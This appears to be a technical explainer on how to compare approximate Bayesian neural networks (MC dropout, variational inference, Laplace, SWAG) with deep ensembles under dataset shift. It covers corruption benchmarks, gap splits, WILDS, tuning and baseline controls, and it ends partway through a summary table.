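# Comparing approximate Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles under dataset shift

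## The question and the shifted data used to test it

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is the study of how reliable a neural network's probabilities are. A network that classifies photographs assigns a probability to every class in its training data. This list of probabilities is its predictive distribution, and the largest probability in the list is its confidence. When a network predicts a number, such as a house price, its predictive distribution is a curve over the possible values.

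An ordinarily trained network computes its predictive distribution from one setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Many other settings would fit the same training data about as well, and they can disagree sharply about an unusual input. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. It combines a prior distribution over the weights θ with the training data D to give the posterior, the distribution over weights that remain plausible in the light of the data, and it averages the predictions over that posterior:

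$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here x* is a new input and y* its unknown answer. The result is usually called the Bayesian model average. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of practical size, so approximate Bayesian methods replace the posterior with a distribution that is easier to sample, such as a Gaussian centred on one trained network. A deep ensemble is a cruder method that averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Researchers have compared these approaches on a large scale since 2019, and the outcome depends a good deal on the data they choose.

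### What the probabilities should do when the data change

A predictive distribution can spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome. For example, a scrawled digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training examples will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. It arises when a network trained on tissue slides from three hospitals is given slides from a fourth. The final probabilities combine both kinds of uncertainty, so a 50–50 output could result from either or both.

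Calibration is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often its predictions are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Deep Ensembles*). If only 60 are correct, the network is overconfident, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a forecaster who predicts the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

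Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a model encounters later. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a photo of a frog in fog should still be labeled "frog". In other cases, the new input belongs to a class the network hasn't learned. Ovadia and colleagues say that as covariate shift grows, accuracy will fall and the predictive distribution should spread out to match, so that calibration stays roughly constant. For inputs from unknown classes, they say the distribution should be close to uniform.

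Calibration under shift matters in practice because it lets a system abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on clear photographs and 60% of the time in snow. If its confidence also drops to about 60% in snow, the system can act on predictions above a confidence threshold and decline the rest or, as Seligmann and colleagues suggest, pass them to a human expert. If its confidence stays at 95%, the wrong predictions pass the threshold too.

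However, more uncertainty is not always better. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a logistic regression with a single input and a boundary between two classes. If the training data lie close to the boundary, the model predicts well across the whole range, including far from those data. If the training data lie only at the extremes, the model predicts poorly near the boundary. Both cases include inputs far from the training data, but this distance reduces accuracy only in the second. A good test therefore records both accuracy and confidence wherever true answers are available.

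### Why an ordinary test set is not enough

Researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest, so the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Good calibration on such a test can come from a correction that works only on that distribution. The standard example is temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by one number fitted on held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that it calibrates a network well on unshifted data but less well as the shift increases. One could refit the number with enough labelled examples from the new distribution, but a system in use seldom has them in time.

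The same weakness affects tests of regression, the prediction of numbers. The usual tests use small tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and draw test rows uniformly from the whole table. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed that such a test set cannot show how a method behaves between clusters of data, because the test rows fall in the same clusters as the training rows. The most common form of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over weights to the posterior by optimisation, was among the best methods on the usual splits, but it failed catastrophically on two of the datasets when the test rows came from a middle region left out of the training data.

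Most tests before 2019 were limited in this way. Some authors had looked at inputs from datasets other than the training set, but Ovadia and colleagues knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison under shift before their own. In 2023 Seligmann and colleagues still complained that researchers typically tested new Bayesian algorithms only on UCI tables, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR, with artificial splits to simulate shift.

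### Graded corruptions

The most widely used shifted images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm to make ImageNet-C. There are 15 types of corruption in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
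- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, making 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption between images, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each one. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at five severities, making 80 versions. For MNIST, they rotated the digits or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts.

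The strength of this design is that the original images and labels stay fixed while one change to the images grows more severe in steps. A tester can then plot accuracy and confidence against severity and see where they diverge. Ovadia and colleagues applied the same idea outside vision to the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million records of online advertisements, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They replaced each categorical value with a random new token at a set probability, which they could raise to increase the shift. They describe the result as a coarse simulation of how categories appear and vanish over time.

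The choice of corruption severity can reverse a ranking of uncertainty methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine scores over all five severity levels because the same corruption can be harmless at one level and ruinous at another. Ovadia and colleagues report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, across corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The lower quartile was 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.031 for a deep ensemble, but the upper quartile was 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Someone who had tested only mild corruptions could well have preferred temperature scaling.

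A network's error on corrupted images also depends on its error on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100. The later ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but it also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When the score counts only the increase in error caused by corruption, ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. An uncertainty method that raises clean accuracy can likewise be more accurate on corrupted images without losing any less accuracy to corruption.

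### When training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. This rule is too weak because many training recipes use augmentation (random changes to the training images), and an augmentation can mimic a corruption without being identical to it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed this first with motion blur. None of their augmentations contained blur, but those that overlaid shifted copies of an image considerably improved accuracy on blurred images, because the overlaid copies look like a blur, while those that changed colours did not improve it.

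For each of 512 augmentation schemes, they then measured resemblance as the distance, in a trained network's feature space, between a corruption and the closest of many sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, so schemes with closer augmentations tended to have lower error.

In the more telling experiment, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the originals. They matched the overall difficulty so that a network with default augmentation had almost the same error on both sets, 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.1% on the new one. Error rose from 11.1% to 16.0% with AugMix, which blends several simple image transforms, and from 17.0% to 23.8% with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches. With a third scheme, AutoAugment, it rose only from 19.4% to 21.0%, so Patch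 Gaussian did better than AutoAugment on the original set but worse on the new one. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage over default training. Several robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not show this pattern of decline.

These figures measure accuracy, not confidence, but the same problem affects comparisons of uncertainty methods. If one method is trained with a strong augmentation and another is not, the difference in their corruption scores partly reflects the augmentation. All methods should therefore use the same training recipe, and Mintun and colleagues make a good case for holding back some dissimilar corruption types until the end.

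### Gaps in the training data

For regression, Foong and colleagues create shift by sorting the rows of a UCI table by one input column, holding out the middle third as the test set, and training on the outer two thirds. They repeat this for every column, so a table with ten inputs gives ten splits. These datasets are known as UCI-Gap. A sound method should do well on the usual random splits, which shows that it can fit the data, and should avoid extreme failures in the gap, where its uncertainty should grow.

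Some gaps are poor tests of uncertainty. On three of the tables that Foong and colleagues tried, an ordinary network with no uncertainty method did comparably well in the gaps, which suggests that the missing data was easy to predict from the rest. A gap is also a poor test if the input has no bearing on the output, because removing its middle values gives a model no reason to become less sure. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) deals with this by cutting gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the output, such as the number of rooms when predicting house prices. Without that precaution, a tester may mark a method down for justified confidence.

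### Natural shift

Corruptions and gaps are easy to control, but nobody meets them in quite that form in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises from the way the data came about. Every example carries a domain d, such as the hospital or the camera it came from, and each domain has its own distribution P_d. Training and test data are two mixtures of these domains with different weights:

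$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in training. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in training, but in different proportions, and the score is usually the model's performance on the group where it does worst. Some datasets combine the two. In FMoW, for example, the training set has satellite images from before 2013 and the test set has images from 2016 or later, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where that accuracy is lowest.

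The table shows Koh and colleagues' results for ordinary networks on Camelyon17 and on the six datasets that Seligmann and colleagues later used for their main comparison.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Measure | Unshifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in photographs | camera | macro F1 (all species count equally) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in tissue slides | hospital | accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 |
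| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | laboratory batch | accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| FMoW | land use from satellite | year and region | worst-region accuracy, % | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite | country | worst urban or rural correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments | group mentioned | accuracy, %: average, then worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | star rating of reviews | reviewer | accuracy, %: average, then 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

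Data with real shifts are needed because, as Koh and colleagues stress, robustness to synthetic shift need not carry over to real shift. A network that handles corrupted images well can still lose accuracy on a new photograph collection. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the real damage looks like the synthetic damage, though they did not test real images. WILDS is biased toward harmful shifts, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially and left out others whose real shifts did little harm. It can therefore show how methods behave when natural shift reduces accuracy, but not how often that happens.

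Part of a drop in performance may also come from harder test data rather than from the shift itself. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. A detector trained in Europe might do poorly in North America simply because the task is harder there, in which case a detector trained in North America would struggle too. Where they can, Koh and colleagues therefore compare the ordinary model with one whose training data included some of the test domains, and score both on the same test distribution. In the table, only RxRx1, FMoW and PovertyMap have this control. Similarly, a network that is less confident in a new region may be responding, correctly, to harder images rather than unfamiliar ones.

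On Camelyon17, an apparent effect of shift came from how the networks applied batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain, rescale internal signals to a standard mean and spread. In training they take the mean and spread from the current batch of images; in testing they normally use running averages saved from training. Slides from a new hospital differ in staining, so the saved averages no longer fit. Following earlier work by Schneider and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues used the statistics of each test batch instead. This entirely removed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals, as well as the large variation between training runs. They concluded that the dataset was of little use for a fair comparison and left it out of their main evaluation.

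The shift between hospitals is real, but most of the damage came through batch normalisation. Recomputing its saved averages on the test data repairs this without a better estimate of uncertainty, but requires test inputs to arrive in batches. Batch normalisation also complicates Bayesian methods, because the saved averages belong to one setting of the weights and each sampled setting needs its own. A tester who overlooks this will blame the posterior approximation for errors caused by mismatched averages.

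### Inputs of unknown classes

A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which are animals and vehicles, must still return ten probabilities for a photograph of a house number. Ovadia and colleagues ran this test with SVHN, a set of house-number images, and tested networks trained on MNIST digits with a dataset called Not-MNIST. In genomics, they trained on 10 classes of bacteria and tested on 60 others. In all three tests, none of the available answers is right, so neither accuracy nor calibration in the usual sense is meaningful on the new data. Researchers can still examine the confidence, or the entropy of the predictive distribution, which is highest when all answers are equally probable.

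A method that makes uncertain predictions on all inputs will also have high entropy on unfamiliar ones, so Ovadia and colleagues plot entropy for known and unknown inputs side by side. A method that does well on this test can still do poorly on corrupted data. Temperature scaling, for example, had the highest entropy on SVHN but lost its calibration on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The names papers give their test sets can also mislead. In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained on ten of the twenty topics in a newsgroup collection, called the other ten "shifted" data, and used sentences from an unrelated corpus as the fully out-of-distribution set. The other ten topics are also unknown classes, though more similar to the training topics, so the results belong with those on SVHN, not those on corrupted images.

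### Tuning and the test shift

Every method has settings, such as a dropout rate or the width of a prior, and choosing them requires validation data. If the validation data have the same shift as the test data, the test no longer measures how the method handles an unforeseen shift. Ovadia et al. tuned on examples held out from the unshifted training set, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 125,000 for ImageNet. For UCI-Gap, Foong et al. and Seligmann et al. both took their validation rows from outside the gap.

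Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the 15 test types to serve as an independent check. Ovadia and colleagues also include Gaussian blur in their test corruptions. This caused no problem for them because they tuned on clean data, but anyone who tuned on the extra set and then used the same test would be testing on a corruption they had already tuned on.

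WILDS instead provides a validation set that is itself shifted but shares no domains with the test set. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test photographs all come from different cameras. Tuning on shifted data suits a developer who knows that new cameras are coming and can collect pictures from a few of them in advance, while tuning on clean data suits one who cannot say what will change. A method can do well with one kind of validation data and poorly with the other, particularly if it has a setting that directly controls how widely its predictions spread, so scores from the two do not belong in the same ranking.

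## Choosing the methods to compare

Almost every method in these comparisons predicts in the same way, by averaging the outputs of several versions of a network. In the integral for the Bayesian model average, each one puts a simpler distribution q(θ) in place of the posterior. It then draws K settings of the weights from q and averages the K predictions:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \;\approx\; \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_k), \qquad \theta_k \sim q(\theta)$$

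Drawing more samples brings the sum closer to the integral over q but does not reduce the difference between q and the true posterior. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five samples for both dropout and variational inference.

Averaging lowers confidence only when the sampled networks disagree. Suppose three of them give the class "frog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 for a foggy photograph. The average is 0.5. If all three gave 0.9, the average would also be 0.9, even if the animal was not a frog. A method helps under shift if its samples agree on familiar inputs and disagree where they are likely to be wrong, which depends on where the samples come from.

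### MC dropout

Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting by setting a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. It is normally turned off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running each input through the network many times with a new random selection of units set to zero each time, and averaging the results. Training does not change, so the method works on any existing network that was trained with dropout, and there is still only one set of weights to store.

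Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting one column of the next weight matrix to zero. Each mask therefore selects one member of a random family of weight matrices:

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Here M_i is the learned matrix for layer i, and p_i is the probability that a unit stays on. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in effect fits this family to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model closely related to a neural network. For regression, they add a constant noise variance to the variance among the outputs, calculated from the dropout rate, the weight decay, the number of training examples and an assumed property of the prior.

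The dropout rate is the most important setting. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that it controls both how strongly dropout regularises the network and how much the sampled predictions vary. The best value for one purpose may not suit the other. In the usual version, training does not adjust the rate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data. If the rate is not tuned to the data, they find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks with shared weights.

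Papers also differ in where they apply dropout. Ovadia and colleagues applied it before every convolutional and dense layer in their CIFAR-10 network, but only before the fully connected layers in their MNIST network. They tuned the dropout rate on both datasets, but fixed it at 0.1 for newsgroup text and 0.2 for bacterial genomes. They also tested dropout before the last layer only, which they list as a separate method. A comparison should therefore report both the dropout rate and the layers where dropout is applied.

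### Variational inference

The optimisation in variational inference (VI) adjusts the parameters φ of a distribution q(θ | φ) until q is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, but it differs only by a constant from a quantity that one can estimate. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, minimise this quantity in their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop:

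$$\mathcal{F}(\varphi) = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta \mid \varphi)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta \mid \varphi)}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big]$$

The KL term penalises a q that is far from the prior. Without it, q would shrink towards a single well-fitting network. The other term rewards weights that give high probability to the training labels, and q would equal the prior if this term were removed.

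In the mean-field version, q gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. The parameters are a mean μ and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation. At each training step, the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise ε, forms the weights

$$\theta = \mu + \log(1 + e^{\rho}) \circ \epsilon$$

Bayes by Backprop learns a normal distribution for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation log(1 + exp(ρ)). The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. Each training step draws ε from a standard normal distribution, sets the weights to μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) ∘ ε (∘ multiplies element by element), computes the loss with these weights, and uses ordinary backpropagation to update μ and ρ. The model stores two numbers per weight instead of one. At test time, the user draws K sets of weights and averages the predictions.

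The prior is the most important choice. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, a narrow one that keeps many weights near zero and a wide one that lets some grow large. They chose the two widths by cross-validation where they could. They also tried adjusting the widths during training, but this made the results worse. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor early weights and then holds the weights near them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction from November 2026, gives standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5 as defaults.

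The weight on the KL term also affects the outcome. Training uses small batches of data, so each batch gets a share of the KL penalty. Blundell and colleagues gave about half of it to the first batch in each pass through the data, a quarter to the second, and so on. The total penalty stays the same, but the prior dominates the early batches and the data dominate the later ones.

Bayes by Backprop is hard to train on deep image networks. To make it work on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues gave only one layer in each residual branch a distribution over its weights. They also removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, carefully tuned the initial values, and fitted the widths of the prior to the data using a later method. Their variational inference (VI) network therefore differs from their other CIFAR-10 networks in more than how it treats uncertainty,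 and its score reflects all of these changes.

Seligmann and colleagues included two newer forms of VI in their comparison. One of them, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), keeps the independent Gaussians of Bayes by Backprop but optimises them with natural gradients, which account for how changing the parameters changes the distribution. IVON gets the variances as a by-product of the optimisation, so it has half as many trainable parameters as Bayes by Backprop. It should also converge faster.

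Rank-1 VI learns a single value for each weight in a layer and multiplies the weight matrix, element by element, by the outer product of two random vectors. Only the vectors have distributions, so the method adds few parameters, and weights in the same layer can vary together. Because the vectors are small, each can have a mixture of several Gaussians as its distribution, which makes the method somewhat like an ensemble. The number of Gaussians is the setting specific to this method.

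### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been trained. Let L(θ) be the training loss including weight decay, and θ̂ the weights at its minimum. In Bayesian terms, L is minus the log of the posterior, up to a constant. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, expand it to second order around θ̂:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H\, (\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta L(\theta)\big|_{\hat\theta}$$

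The first-order term disappears because the slope is zero at a minimum. Taking the exponential of −L then gives a Gaussian:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\theta;\ \hat\theta,\ H^{-1}\big)$$

The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it is flat. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance γ², which adds γ⁻² to the curvature in every direction. The variance of q is therefore about γ² in directions that the data hardly constrain. The prior variance is the main setting because it controls how uncertain the method is about anything the training data did not determine.

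For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so every practical version simplifies it. Some versions keep only the diagonal, while others use a Kronecker factorisation, which represents the curvature within each layer as a product of two smaller matrices. Daxberger and colleagues found the diagonal version significantly worse. They recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain and keeping the earlier layers fixed. When applied to an already trained network, this usually gave better results than including all the weights, which tended to underfit. However, Gillis and Trappenberg note that a last-layer method ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. For example, if fog causes those layers to compute the features of a stone from an image of a frog, the method treats those features as certain.

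The last-layer version does not need to draw samples. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's weights, so a Gaussian over those weights gives a Gaussian over the logits. With two classes, the standard probit approximation averages over this Gaussian by dividing the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. A mean logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when v is zero, but 0.79 when v is 10. Since v depends on the input, this correction can grow on unfamiliar inputs.

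Daxberger and colleagues warn that sampling the weights can perform poorly when all of them are uncertain and the usual curvature approximations are used. An alternative is to replace the network with its linear approximation around θ̂. Two papers that both report "Laplace" may therefore differ in which weights are treated as uncertain, how the curvature is approximated and how predictions are made.

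One can set the prior variance to the value that gives the best likelihood on validation data or the highest marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood estimates how well the model as a whole explains the training data, and it needs no validation set. Some papers have also used out-of-distribution data to choose the variance. In a comparison under shift, this gives the Laplace approximation information that the other methods lack, unless they are also tuned on that data.

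The Laplace approximation requires storing only the trained network and the curvature matrices. Packages such as *laplax* (2025) can add it to a trained network, which makes it one of the easier methods to include in a comparison.

### SWAG

SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but bases the Gaussian's shape on the path the weights take during training rather than on the curvature. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) first train a network in the usual way, then continue with a fairly high, constant learning rate so that the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions instead of settling at one point. In their CIFAR experiments, they trained for 300 passes through the data and recorded the weights once per pass after the 160th.

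From these snapshots, the algorithm keeps a running mean of the weights, θ̄, and a running mean of their squares. The difference between the mean square and the squared mean is the variance of each weight, which gives a diagonal matrix Σ_diag. To capture how weights move together, it also stores the last R deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D̂. The resulting distribution is

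$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\Big(\theta;\ \bar\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{R-1}\hat D \hat D^{\top}\Big)\Big)$$

The factor of one half is needed because both parts of the covariance include the variance of the weights. The user must store θ̄, Σ_diag and the R deviation vectors, each the size of the network.

Maddox and colleagues drew 30 samples at test time. In one test on CIFAR-100, about three samples were enough to match the NLL of a network with the mean weights θ̄, but accuracy took about 30 samples to stabilise. After each draw, they recomputed the batch normalisation statistics on training data, and skipping this step made the NLL significantly worse.

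The learning rate in SWAG's collection phase matters most because it affects how far the weights move and hence how wide the Gaussian becomes. A theory predicts the best rate, but its assumptions do not hold for deep networks. Maddox and colleagues calculated a rate of about 4, whereas a usable one is around 0.1. They advise choosing the rate by likelihood on validation data. They also expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, because the training path covers only a small part of the weight space.

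### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training M networks of the same architecture, each from its own random initial weights and with the training data in a different random order, and averaging their predicted distributions with equal weight. They recommend five networks by default. They also describe optional adversarial training, which adds inputs altered slightly to raise the loss.

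Each network in a deep ensemble is trained on the whole training set. Older ensembles often train each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. Random initialization and shuffling made the networks different enough from one another.

For regression, network m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The ensemble's mean μ_* is the average of the means, and its variance is

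$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The main setting is M, the number of networks that a deep ensemble must store and run on every test input. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. The random initial values also matter, and they are easily lost when all the members start from the same pretrained network. In that case, Seligmann and colleagues gave only the last layers different initial values. They still call the result a deep ensemble, although its members start much closer together.

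### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an "alternative to Bayesian NNs". Their argument concerns the case where none of the available models is correct. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is true, and it averages over settings only because the true one is uncertain. As data accumulate, the average concentrates on the single best setting. An ensemble keeps combining its models however much data there is, and the combination can represent functions that no single member can. They also point out that even an exact Bayesian model average need not be robust to dataset shift.

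Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, regard deep ensembles as a way of approximating the Bayesian model average. If the approximate posterior q places a weight of 1/M on each of the M trained networks, the average prediction over q is exactly the ensemble's prediction. In a small regression problem, they compared an ensemble of 50 networks and variational inference (VI) against a close approximation of the true Bayesian prediction. The ensemble was closer to it, while VI was overconfident between clusters of data.

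However, an ensemble is a crude approximation to the posterior. It weights every network equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one, and ignores the surrounding region. Adding members gives a better estimate of the distribution of solutions that training reaches, but this distribution need not match the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg cite later work that narrows the gap, including a variant that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, but they say that the standard method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

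Whether ensembles count as Bayesian does not affect any score, but it affects how people summarise the results. Ovadia and colleagues list ensembles as non-Bayesian, while Seligmann and colleagues count them as Bayesian. People could therefore summarise the same table as "ensembles beat Bayesian methods" or "the best Bayesian method is an ensemble", so it is clearer to name the methods.

### One mode or several

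The posterior of a large network has many modes, which are separate regions of weight space where the network fits the data well. Bayes by Backprop, IVON, Laplace and SWAG are single-mode approximations because each describes the neighbourhood of one trained solution. A deep ensemble can reach several modes and so include quite different solutions, but it represents each mode by a single point, which leaves out the small variations around that point.

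MC dropout is harder to classify. Gal and Ghahramani call its distribution highly multimodal because each column of a weight matrix is either zero or at its learned value, which gives a separate spike for every mask. Later authors class it as single-mode because every mask applies to the same learned weights. Gillis and Trappenberg say the samples are confined to a narrow region around one solution. Both descriptions can be true, because the spikes of q can all lie in the same mode of the posterior. The single-mode description is more useful for predicting how the method behaves under shift.

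One can cover several modes and their surroundings by training a single-mode method several times from different starts and pooling the samples. With M runs and S samples from each, the prediction is

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_{m,s}), \qquad \theta_{m,s} \sim q_m(\theta)$$

Wilson and Izmailov call this MultiSWAG when each q_m is a SWAG Gaussian. Seligmann and colleagues call the general form MultiX, where X is the method used in each run, and test MultiX versions of all their single-mode methods, including dropout and Bayes by Backprop.

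Maddox and colleagues tested ensembles of SWAG models on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of three conventionally trained networks had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, lower is better) of 0.692, and an ensemble of five had 0.648. One SWAG model reached 0.660, and an ensemble of three reached 0.618. These results cover only one architecture and unshifted data, but they suggest that variation within a mode and variation between modes can each improve NLL.

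Several other methods are designed to produce the variety of an ensemble in a single training run. Stein variational gradient descent, which Seligmann and colleagues also tested, trains several networks together and adds a term that pushes their weights apart. BatchEnsemble gives each member its own small modification of a shared weight matrix, using the same outer-product construction as Rank-1 VI. Gillis and Trappenberg report recent work in which BatchEnsemble's members computed nearly identical functions. A method with "ensemble" in its name may therefore cover only one mode, which a tester can check by measuring how often its members disagree.

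### The controls

Every comparison needs a single, ordinarily trained network as a baseline, because the other methods add computation or complexity and should improve on it to justify that. The baseline should match the tested method in everything except the averaging of predictions. For Laplace, it is the network the Gaussian is fitted around, and for MC dropout it is the same network with dropout switched off at test time. For a deep ensemble, the baseline score is the average of the members' individual scores, not the best member's score.

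The right control for SWAG is the single network with the mean weights θ̄, since averaging weights along the training path already improves a network. Maddox and colleagues found that the two had similar accuracy. Wilson and Izmailov compared MultiSWAG with an ensemble of such mean-weight networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images. With few members, both methods beat a deep ensemble at every level of blur, so weight averaging probably accounts for part of MultiSWAG's advantage. On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG did significantly better than either kind of ensemble, which is better evidence that the Gaussian itself helps.

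The other necessary control is temperature scaling. With logits z and a positive temperature T, the probability of class c is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

The user chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. For example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94 when T = 1 and 0.74 when T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. T is also the same for every input, so a correction fitted on clear photographs can be too small for foggy ones.

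Comparing against temperature scaling shows whether a method does more than lower an overconfident network's confidence on every input. In Maddox and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR and ImageNet tests, the mean-weight network with temperature scaling often came close to SWAG. When they tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs, temperature scaling no longer calibrated the predictions well, and SWAG did significantly better. Without temperature scaling in the comparison, SWAG's advantage would have looked much the same in both settings.

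Temperature scaling is also worth applying to the methods under test. Gillis and Trappenberg cite one study which found that common scores on unshifted data exaggerate the gains from ensembles unless the tester also controls for calibration, and another which found that the advantage of ensembles narrows once their members are well calibrated. Comparing a scaled single network with an unscaled ensemble would therefore be unfair.

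Some methods do not belong in the same ranking. Ovadia and colleagues left out detectors that train on known out-of-distribution data or with a "none of the above" class, because these rely on different assumptions about the data. Seligmann and colleagues included SNGP, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process and has no distribution over the weights, but caution that its results are not directly comparable with those of the other methods.

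| Method | Source of samples | Modes covered | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none: one set of trained weights | one, as a point | training recipe |
| Temperature scaling | none: one network with rescaled logits | one, as a point | held-out data used to fit T |
| MC dropout | random masks on one trained network | one | dropout rate |
| Bayes by Backprop | an independent Gaussian for each weight | one | prior |
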